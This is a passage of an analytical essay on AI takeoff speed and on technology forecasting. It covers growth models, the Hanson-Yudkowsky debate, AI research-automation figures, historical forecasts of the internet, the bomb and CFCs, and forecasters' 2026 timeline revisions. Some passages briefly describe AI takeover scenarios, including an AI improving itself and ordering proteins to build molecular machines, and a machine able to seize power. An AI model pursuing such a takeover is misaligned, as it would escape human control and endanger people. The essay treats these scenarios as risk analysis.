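The most careful attempt is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), by David Roodman, an economist who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He added random shocks to the equation and fitted it to data on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars, and a shock in one century affects growth in later ones. Roodman estimated b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which makes a value of zero very unlikely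 if the model is right. The median date for the explosion was 2047. A companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), gives a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. In the fitted model, the probability that no explosion ever comes was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

A probability that small assumes that the model is right. Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing its forecast with what followed. World output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the histories simulated from 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the model's forecasts. Every data point since 1990 has been low relative to the forecasts. The model therefore underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and has overestimated it in recent decades.

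Recent growth has been well below what a hyperbolic curve predicts. On such a curve, the growth rate is 1 divided by the product of b and the years remaining. With b at 0.55 and 28 years left, growth in 2019 should have been about 6.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which means it grew by less than 4% a year on average. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, also finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged very significantly behind the long-term trend.

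The theory behind the curve is harder to dismiss than the dates. Only one person at a time can use most inputs to production, but everybody can use the same idea at once. Roodman imagines an economy that begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people double the first three, which doubles output, and double technology, which doubles output again, to four. With four times as much to invest, the next generation triples every input, including technology, and output rises to 36. The economist Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this acceleration only by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever people spend on research.

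When Roodman added natural resources to the same model, it produced a boom followed by a crash, because output used up the resources it needed. He does not treat the crash as a forecast, partly because people in the model never change their behaviour in response to it. But he concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and may grow or shrink sharply. Such an economy could collapse even if nobody builds a superhuman machine, which gives reason for concern beyond the singularity.

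### History as a sequence of growth modes

Hanson, who organized the 1998 debate, thought that history had accelerated in a few steps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), he modelled world output over two million years as a succession of economies, each growing exponentially at its own fixed rate. A new way of living begins as a small part of the old economy but grows much faster, so it eventually becomes most of the economy and total growth speeds up to match it. Hanson later restated the argument with rounder numbers for a general audience in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum.

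| Growth mode | Doubling time in Hanson's preferred fit | Doubling time in IEEE Spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month |

The forecast in the last row comes from assuming that the next mode will speed growth up by about as much as earlier ones did. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson puts past speedups at between 60-fold and 250-fold. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, which is longer than the article's range of a week to a month. That range follows only if the 6.3 years from the original fit is used instead of 15.

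That 6.3-year figure is doubtful. It describes how fast industry would grow once it had fully taken over, and Hanson's fit placed the point where the new mode outweighs the old one in 2020. World growth should therefore have been speeding up by now, but it hasn't. The preferred fit also underestimated growth when Hanson used only the data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the next century, but output grew 37-fold. A rival version with four simple exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, but its next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years.

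The date of the next transition is even less certain. The economy doubled about nine times under foraging and seven times under farming. IEEE Spectrum counted ten doublings so far under industry, so a new mode is overdue if the pattern holds. Hanson also considered an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared. If industry lasts for as many doublings, the change would come around 2075. Both estimates extrapolate from two or three transitions, one of which did not involve an economy. In another version of the paper, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode.

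The step model fits the past better than a single hyperbola. Hanson's versions of it have an average error of under 2%, while the best hyperbola is off by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. Hanson's versions fit better partly because they have more adjustable parameters.

If Hanson is right, a singularity would be one of a series. He counts the arrivals of farming and industry as singularities, so the next would be at least the third. Nobody had named either of these transitions in advance as an endpoint. Farmers and manufacturers adopted new methods for local reasons and changed the world's growth rate without knowing it. Both transitions were fast for their times, since each took less time than the old economy needed to double. A comparable transition today would take less than 15 years. Hanson sketches a much faster one, in which the economy would double annually within three years of the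 first noticeable departure from normal growth and might grow a millionfold within two more years.

### A local jump or a widespread rise

Hanson thought the next mode would probably come from machines that can do most human work, because human time is the scarcest thing in the economy and wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Yudkowsky agreed that such machines were important but expected one of them to race ahead of everybody else. The two argued about it on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, according to the Alignment Forum page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. A book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues contains the exchange. "Foom" is their word for a sudden jump in an AI's ability.

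In Hanson's view, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes it, many people invent and improve many technologies over decades, and each becomes a starting point for others, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. He argued in IEEE Spectrum that even a great improvement in one part of a complex product improves the whole only a little, because the product has thousands of parts. The world economy has more parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve most smoothly of all. His own data nevertheless contain two great jumps, which he attributes to the very few innovations that affect almost every part at once.

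In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that the result depends on the return on each improvement, meaning how much further improvement it brings. This return also determines whether Good's loop fizzles out. If it is slightly above break-even, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, a view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. If the return is high and arrives quickly, a single system improves too fast for anyone else to catch up.

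His illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942. Each neutron released in the pile led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi had calculated the threshold and pulled out the control rod a little at a time. Someone who had only watched the neutron count, and added more uranium expecting the same pattern to continue, might have killed many students.

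The reactor is a good argument against relying on past growth curves, including Roodman's and Hanson's, because past growth may not reveal a threshold in the process behind it. It does not show that AI has such a threshold. To argue that it does, Yudkowsky cited evolution, which did not need exponentially more time to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than it had needed for the previous step. He added that people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could. In reply to objections like Benford's, he argued that a capable agent looks for a way round an obstacle, unlike uranium bricks, which don't push the control rod back out.

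Hanson's main objection is that a single AI, even one as able as a person, would contribute very little compared with an economy of billions of people, so most improvements to it would come from outside. One piece of later evidence supports him. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI uses up its first rapid improvements, becomes intelligent enough to predict the structures of proteins, and then orders custom proteins by email to build molecular machines. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction in 2020, but it was a specialized program that did not improve itself, and DeepMind soon made its results available to biologists everywhere. However, AlphaFold also removed one obstacle that a later, more dangerous machine would have faced.

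The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a measurable test for the disagreement. According to AI Impacts, he defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times today's rate, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

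AI Impacts applied the same test to the past, looking for times when output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The only cases were between 4000 and 3000 BCE and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, when the estimates are roughest. The industrial revolution counts as slow. Hanson is a gradualist more about where growth happens than about how fast it is, and his next growth mode might not count as slow. In his sketch, output is doubling annually within three years of the first visible change, which leaves little time for a four-year doubling beforehand.

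A takeoff can also fail Christiano's test without any jump in technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part begins at 0.1% of output and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then rises by about 3%, 5%, 12% and 44% in the first four years, or 75% altogether. In the fifth year it rises by 145%, so the first one-year doubling comes before any four-year doubling.

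An important jump can also fail to show up in world output. A *discontinuity* is a jump well above the past trend in some measure, and its size is often given as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of 15,000 tonnes of TNT. In the previous thousand years, chemists had made explosives only about three times as powerful as gunpowder, weight for weight. At that pace, the bomb represented nearly seven thousand years of progress. Yet no single technology had much visible effect on world growth in the statistics that Hanson used for 1950 to 2003. A takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky fears might not show up in growth statistics either, since a machine able to seize power would not have to sell anything first.

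### The feedback loops in AI research

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides Good's loop into three, which makes it easier to say where and how fast an explosion would happen. In the first loop, AI writes better AI software. In the second, it designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them. Each loop has a built-in delay, like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a factory takes years.

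| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip design | Many months | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | About 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The odds apply to each loop on its own once AI does all the work in it, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. With all three loops running, Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 90%.

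A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If AI does all the research, and its total effort rises in step with its software, then b in the opening equation equals 1 − 1/r, where r is the number of doublings of output per doubling of effort. At an r of 1.2, each doubling of software quality takes about 11% less time than the one before. At 3.6 it takes about 40% less time, and at 0.4 it takes nearly three times as long. The range therefore includes both the fizzle and the explosion that Yudkowsky describes, and everything in between.

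Whether an explosion would look more like Yudkowsky's account or Hanson's depends on which of the three loops it involves. An explosion in software alone could happen within one or two companies that already have the chips, which is close to Yudkowsky's local jump. Forethought expects that it would concentrate power in the hands of their owners. An explosion that needed new factories would begin slowly and involve chip-makers and industrial workers in many countries, as Hanson would expect. Forethought also describes a path on which software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until the slower loops catch up. People might experience this as two separate shocks.

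AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research and development AI does. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents finished about 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

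Anthropic's figure favours the software explosion, because the share rose quickly and entirely inside one company. OpenAI's favours a more gradual path, because research needs many kinds of work and the kinds that AI does badly hold back the rest, as Hanson argues about complex products. But neither figure measures how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. At 46% it would run 1.85 times as fast, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times. Both sides should therefore expect a modest speedup today, and the decisive evidence may come only when people do very little of the work.

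### Speed and the chance to learn from failure

Suppose a regulator needs two years to investigate an accident and change the rules. If the technology doubles in power every 15 years, it is about 10% more powerful when the new rules arrive. If it doubles every year, it is four times as powerful, and the rules may still be somewhat useful. If it doubles every month, it is nearly 17 million times as powerful, and the regulator has learned almost nothing from the accident about the machines now running. Von Neumann's long sequence of small, correct decisions is possible in the first case and perhaps the second.

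The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also disagree about speed. For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to help extract the two men's arguments from podcast interviews. LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable because developers improve systems step by step, breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, and people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy argues that people recover from mistakes in computer security but get no second chance after an existential catastrophe. Koçak and colleagues found that both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but differ over how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

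A slow takeoff settles only the first of these questions. Extra years help if early failures are survivable and resemble the later, worse ones, but they help much less if the systems fail harmlessly until they are powerful enough to do irreversible damage. More time is still worth having. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

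Steady progress can also cause sudden change. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson compares human tasks to a landscape and machine abilities to a rising sea. While the water climbs a slope, machines take over a few tasks at a time, and they often raise wages by making the remaining human work more valuable, as mass production did for car designers. But if many jobs require about the same level of ability, they form a plateau, and a small further rise floods them all at once. In the extreme case, wages fall so low that most people cannot live on what they earn. A government that waited for wages to fall before planning another way for people to support themselves might have only a few years to do so.

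## How foreseeable were the internet, the smartphone and the bomb?

Planning for a technology before it does damage requires a forecast, which can fail in four ways. People may fail to foresee the invention itself, when it will arrive, what people will use it for, or how it will affect society once it is common. In 1890 a well-informed engineer could have foreseen the motor car, because a few already existed, and could have guessed that people would use it much as they used carriages. Predicting when ordinary families would own one was harder. Hardly anybody foresaw the suburbs that cars made possible, or that road accidents would one day kill more than a million people a year.

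### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some of this ignorance is unavoidable. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked thinkers, especially Marxists, who claimed to have found laws of historical development.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
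3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise, but knowledge doesn't influence everything equally. Demographers can estimate how many seventy-year-olds will be alive in 2050 because they have all been born already. Only a discovery that greatly changed death rates would upset the estimate.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. The simplest defence of that premise is that anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives the example of someone in the Old Stone Age who predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The speaker describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents it. Popper also argued more formally that no predictor, human or machine, can calculate its own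 future results before it reaches them. He applied this to whole societies of scientists as well as to individuals.

The premise is true of a discovery's content but not of everything else about it. A person can predict that mathematicians will settle a conjecture without knowing the proof. In 1961 American engineers could say that people would probably reach the moon within the decade, although nobody had designed the craft that would land there. Good likewise described his ultraintelligent machine by what it would do, not by how it would work, so Popper's argument doesn't count against his prediction. Discoveries are also usually made some time before they are used, and during that time a forecaster can predict the use without knowing any future science. More than six years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the bombing of Hiroshima.

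Popper ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it, and he allowed conditional forecasts, such as an economist's of what will happen if a government controls rents. For technology, his argument rules out a complete list of future inventions, so nobody can be sure that the dangers now under discussion are the only ones. It can't be used to estimate how many others there are or how bad they would be. It also can't explain why so many people misjudged the internet, because the internet's builders already had most of the science they needed in the 1960s.

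### What people foresaw about the internet and the smartphone

In April 1968 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who ran the Pentagon office that was about to build the ARPANET, published the article *The Computer as a Communication Device*. The ARPANET, the ancestor of the internet, carried its first message eighteen months later. They predicted that within a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face. They also expected people to form online communities around common interests instead of a common location, and each user to have a program that handled minor business for them.

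That was a remarkable forecast of the invention and its uses, though most people did not go online for another thirty years. Licklider and Taylor's social forecasts were much worse. They expected life online to be happier, because people would choose their companions by shared interests rather than accidents of proximity. They also suggested that unemployment would disappear for ever, since adapting the network's software would provide endless work. Their best social insight was to ask whether being online would be a privilege or a right. They feared that a network open only to a favoured few would widen the gap in intellectual opportunity.

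Vinge wrote in 1993 that people vastly underestimated the power and influence of the internet, and he saw its anarchic growth as evidence of its potential. Sceptics continued to underestimate it over the next few years. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking down a computer hacker, argued in *Newsweek* in February 1995 that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. He also doubted that people would shop online, partly because there was no trustworthy way to send money. In December 1995 Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, wrongly predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996.

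Stoll was wrong about the uses of the internet, but his complaint about its discussion boards has held up better than Licklider and Taylor's optimism. Anyone could post cheaply and instantly, and he thought the result resembled citizens' band radio, with harassment and anonymous threats. So a person can misjudge what people will do with a technology and still notice something important about how they will treat one another.

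The most notorious forecast about mobile phones greatly underestimated how many there would be. *The Economist* reported in 1999 that the telephone company AT&T had asked the consultants McKinsey in the early 1980s how many cellular phones would be in use by the end of the century, and that McKinsey had estimated about 900,000. Accounts differ on whether this meant the United States or the world, but Americans alone had more than 100 million by the end of 2000. McKinsey had based its estimate on the phones of the time, which were heavy, expensive to use and quick to run out of power. AT&T stayed out of the business, then paid about $11.5 billion for a cellular company in 1994.

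Two novelists described the smartphone better than forecasters who were trying to estimate a market. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* quotes their predictions from 1964. Isaac Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and photographs and to read passages from books. Arthur C. Clarke wrote that, perhaps within fifty years, people could reach friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, and could conduct business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London.

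When Apple announced the iPhone in 2007, the head of Microsoft, Steve Ballmer, said it had no chance of winning a significant share of the market. Steve Jobs himself aimed for only 1% of the world's phone sales in 2008. The first iPhone ran only Apple's programs and web pages. The App Store, which let other companies sell software for the phone and led to most of the smartphone's later uses, opened a year later.

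Few of these forecasters thought much about effects beyond the user. They did not predict that local newspapers would lose the classified advertisements that paid for their reporting, or that most adults would choose to carry a device that can record their movements. Even now, researchers dispute how much harm phones and social media do to young people.

E. M. Forster came surprisingly close to foreseeing the internet in his story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live alone in underground rooms, know thousands of others through screens and speaking tubes, and find it unpleasant to meet in person. But Forster didn't say when or how such a world would come about. A forecast is useful only if other people have some reason to pick it out, and a legislator in 1995 had no way to tell that this story deserved more attention than hundreds of other imagined futures.

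### The bomb and the refrigerator

H. G. Wells gave the atomic bomb its name in *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel that drew on the chemist Frederick Soddy's work on radium. In it, a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, and airmen drop atomic bombs on cities in a world war in the 1950s. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and thought of a nuclear chain reaction in the autumn of 1933. He patented the idea and arranged for the British Admiralty to keep it secret, though he did not yet know which element would work.

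After the discovery of fission in uranium, Szilard could be specific about the bomb. In 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about it. As Nielsen points out, Szilard and Einstein gave Roosevelt detailed claims about which materials would be fissionable, how a runaway reaction would follow, why German trade policy mattered, and what American institutions should do. But they misjudged how the bomb would be delivered, suspecting that it might be too heavy for an aircraft and would have to arrive by ship. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, went further. They warned the British government that fallout would kill civilians, that no shelter would be effective on a large scale, and that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one.

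This knowledge was hard to convey to people who didn't know the physics behind it. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, called the bomb project a foolish mistake and said, as an expert in explosives, that the bomb would never go off. Nielsen defends him against the usual charge that he lacked imagination. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy and knew the navy's weapons well. Someone who doesn't know nuclear physics can reasonably think that two inert lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, cannot destroy a city when brought together. Foreseeability therefore depends on what the observer knows, and in 1940 the bomb was foreseeable to a few dozen physicists but close to unthinkable for almost everybody else.

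Even the physicists missed a possible effect of nuclear war that might kill more people than the explosions. In 1982 and 1983, scientists first published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests far from any target. By then, the superpowers had built tens of thousands of warheads without considering this effect.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, have almost the opposite history. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases that were poisonous or flammable, and leaks killed people. In 1928 the engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found a CFC that was neither. Midgley demonstrated this to other chemists in 1930 by inhaling the gas and breathing it out over a candle, which went out. People later used CFCs in spray cans, foams and air conditioners. In 1973 the chemist James Lovelock and two colleagues reported that these gases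 had spread through the whole atmosphere, and added that this posed no conceivable hazard.

A year later, 46 years after CFCs were invented, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified the hazard. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Their theory did not predict the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which British scientists reported in 1985, because chemists had overlooked reactions on polar clouds that contribute to the worst damage. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs. Simulations by Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA, published in 2009, suggest that without such controls about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

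| | Invention | Date | Uses | Social or physical effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Described in 1968, before it existed | Expected decades too early | Partly foreseen; many experts still doubted them in 1995 | Mostly missed |
| Smartphone | Roughly described in 1964 | Asimov's date, 2014, was slightly late | Mostly missed, even by its maker | Mostly missed |
| Atomic bomb | Named in 1914, worked out by 1940 | Wells was about a decade late | Foreseen, apart from details of delivery | Deterrence foreseen; the effect of smoke on climate missed for decades |
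| CFCs | Deliberately sought | Not an issue | Refrigeration foreseen | Damage to ozone missed for 46 years |

In these cases, the most surprising technologies were not always the most dangerous. People foresaw the bomb better than any of the others, and it is the most dangerous. The effect of CFCs was a complete surprise and could have been disastrous. The internet and the smartphone also surprised people, but neither has come close to causing a global catastrophe. Communications satellites, which Clarke described in 1945, were foreseen and have been mostly useful. Five examples can't establish how often danger and surprise coincide, but they do show that a danger people can name may still be large, and that an invention whose effects nobody predicted need not be ruinous.

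Foresight also does not always lead to safety. Nielsen suggests that any sufficiently strong argument for an existential risk will probably lead people to avert it. But Szilard's strong argument led the American government to start work on the bomb, because he and Roosevelt feared that Germany would build one first. Midgley's other famous product was leaded petrol. Workers who made it died of lead poisoning in the 1920s, and public-health specialists warned that it endangered the public too, yet it was still sold somewhere until 2021. CFCs were easier to deal with because nobody gained from the damage to ozone and manufacturers could make substitutes. A warning about superintelligence resembles Szilard's more than Molina and Rowland's, since a convincing account of how powerful a machine would be also gives competitors a reason to build it.

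### How well long-range forecasts score

Famous forecasts are a biased sample, because people remember the brilliant ones and the ridiculous ones. Scoring every prediction a forecaster made would give better evidence, but that is difficult. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and concluded that they provide little evidence about accuracy. Many were too vague to judge, and even for precise ones it might be hard to find out whether they came true.

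Kurzweil has made many predictions that his critics can score. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying rates of technological change because businesses so often fail through bad timing rather than an inability to build what they intend. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 statements. Armstrong gave each of nine volunteers the statements in a different random order to mark on a five-point scale from true to false. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers, recruited through a website, judged only 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil's own counts were 102 correct out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%).

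Part of the gap comes from how people count predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Counted as two predictions, this scores 50%, even though the only surprising part was wrong. Kurzweil may also have interpreted his predictions more generously than strangers did. A later group of volunteers scored his predictions for 2019. Karnofsky reports that they judged 52% to be false outright, and that false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil's forecasts got worse the further ahead he looked, as one would expect if he was extending trends that did not last.

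The economist Tyler Cowen, who doubts that anyone can foresee the effects of AI, had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future, excluding those famous for being right. Karnofsky tried to answer by asking Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the non-fiction of Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom people remember for their stories rather than their accuracy. Its researchers gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and extracted every prediction they could find. Contractors scored each one as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. Most predictions had no date, so the researchers usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky then kept only predictions with a horizon of at least thirty years.

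Asimov was right on 44% of the predictions that the scorers could settle, Clarke on 47% and Heinlein on 32%. The differences were larger on difficult predictions, where Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Karnofsky concludes that the record looks "fine", though he admits that there is no benchmark for "fine". He disagreed with some of the scores, and thought many of Clarke's correct predictions were unexciting because they predicted slow progress.

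Karnofsky also gives separate figures for predictions about what technology would be able to do. Subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture.

| | What technology could do | How it would interact with the economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 correct (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
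| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three men predicted technology better than they predicted its effects, and the history of the internet and the smartphone follows the same pattern. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and predictions about culture may be vaguer and so easier to mark wrong. Still, this is the best numerical evidence that social effects are the hardest of the four things to foresee.

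Professional forecasters have not clearly done better than novelists. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organization, published long lists of expected innovations, and a later study judged about 45% of those it scored to be accurate. Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener as having been 90% to 95% sure, and so considers them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky answers that a forecaster can be overconfident and still informative, since being right almost half the time about surprising things is an achievement. A list that is 45% accurate can help someone decide which dangers deserve research, but it is not reliable enough to justify staking everything on one item.

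### Dating the endpoint

Writers have predicted superhuman machine intelligence for more than sixty years, but they have been much less successful at predicting its date. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist within the twentieth century. In 1993 Vinge mentioned a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and responded by giving a range of 2005 to 2030. Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence in 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045.

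For years Vinge and Kurzweil looked too optimistic, but recent forecasts have mostly erred by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd thinks people would have done well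 to assume that anything promised in six months would take between six and eighteen.

Most forecasters were right about one thing that Todd checked, that there would be no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026. This doesn't fit the pattern in the novelists' scores, but predicting that little will change in a year or two is much easier than predicting how a society will change over thirty years.

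The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has publicly revised its forecast dates often enough to show how unstable they are. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, described AI research becoming fully automated during 2027. The group later explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year and that its median dates were later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the group raised to 75% in July. But *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly moved and that they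 felt somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. In August, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, meaning a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will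 beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Paul Christiano, who devised the economic test for a slow takeoff, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

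Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely confirms METR's findings but thinks people are revising too quickly. METR measured how fast AI research is going, not whether a machine superhuman at AI research would soon become superhuman at everything else. People with later dates dispute that it would, arguing that progress in other fields depends on collecting data from the world, which takes time however clever the researcher is. Tadepalli also suspects that computing power for experiments explains some of the acceleration. The objection about other fields is a good reason to doubt the 35% to 65%, but a much weaker reason to doubt the forecast about AI research.

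If the new dates are right, Vinge's range will have been a good forecast, made about 34 years ahead. He deserves some credit for stating a range plainly. But many people have predicted the arrival of thinking machines, so some were bound to look wise afterwards. I. J. Good reasoned in much the same way as Vinge and was wrong by at least 25 years.

For anyone who has to prepare, recent changes in the forecasts matter more than past successes. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, which left more than two years. By mid-November the forecast was 2027, which left between six weeks and thirteen and a half months. Ozone scientists had 13 years between the first warning and the treaty. The date of the endpoint is now foreseeable to within a few years, but that may be all the time left to prepare. Nobody can score forecasts of what follows superhuman intelligence,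 and the novelists' record suggests trusting them less than forecasts of the invention itself.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described the resulting difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't yet know which changes it needs. By the time its harmful effects are obvious, factories, laws, habits and other technologies have adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads, a problem that tar later solved. The commission might have been able to influence how towns grew around the car, but it had no reason to try.

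Email is a more recent case. When engineers wrote its basic rules in 1982, the network had a few hundred computers and most users trusted one another, so the rules included no way to check who had sent a message. Adding one then would have meant persuading a few hundred administrators. By the time fraud and junk mail became serious problems, hundreds of millions of people depended on the old rules, and engineers have been adding partial remedies ever since.

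The bomb does not fit the dilemma, because Szilard understood the danger while the technology was still an idea. Early in 1939 he asked physicists to keep their results on chain reactions secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs. Szilard failed because he could not control his rivals, and better knowledge of the effects would not have helped him. CFCs fit only the first half of the dilemma. Their effects were unknown when they were new, but industry could replace them even after coming to depend on them, because only a few companies made them and other chemicals could do the same jobs.

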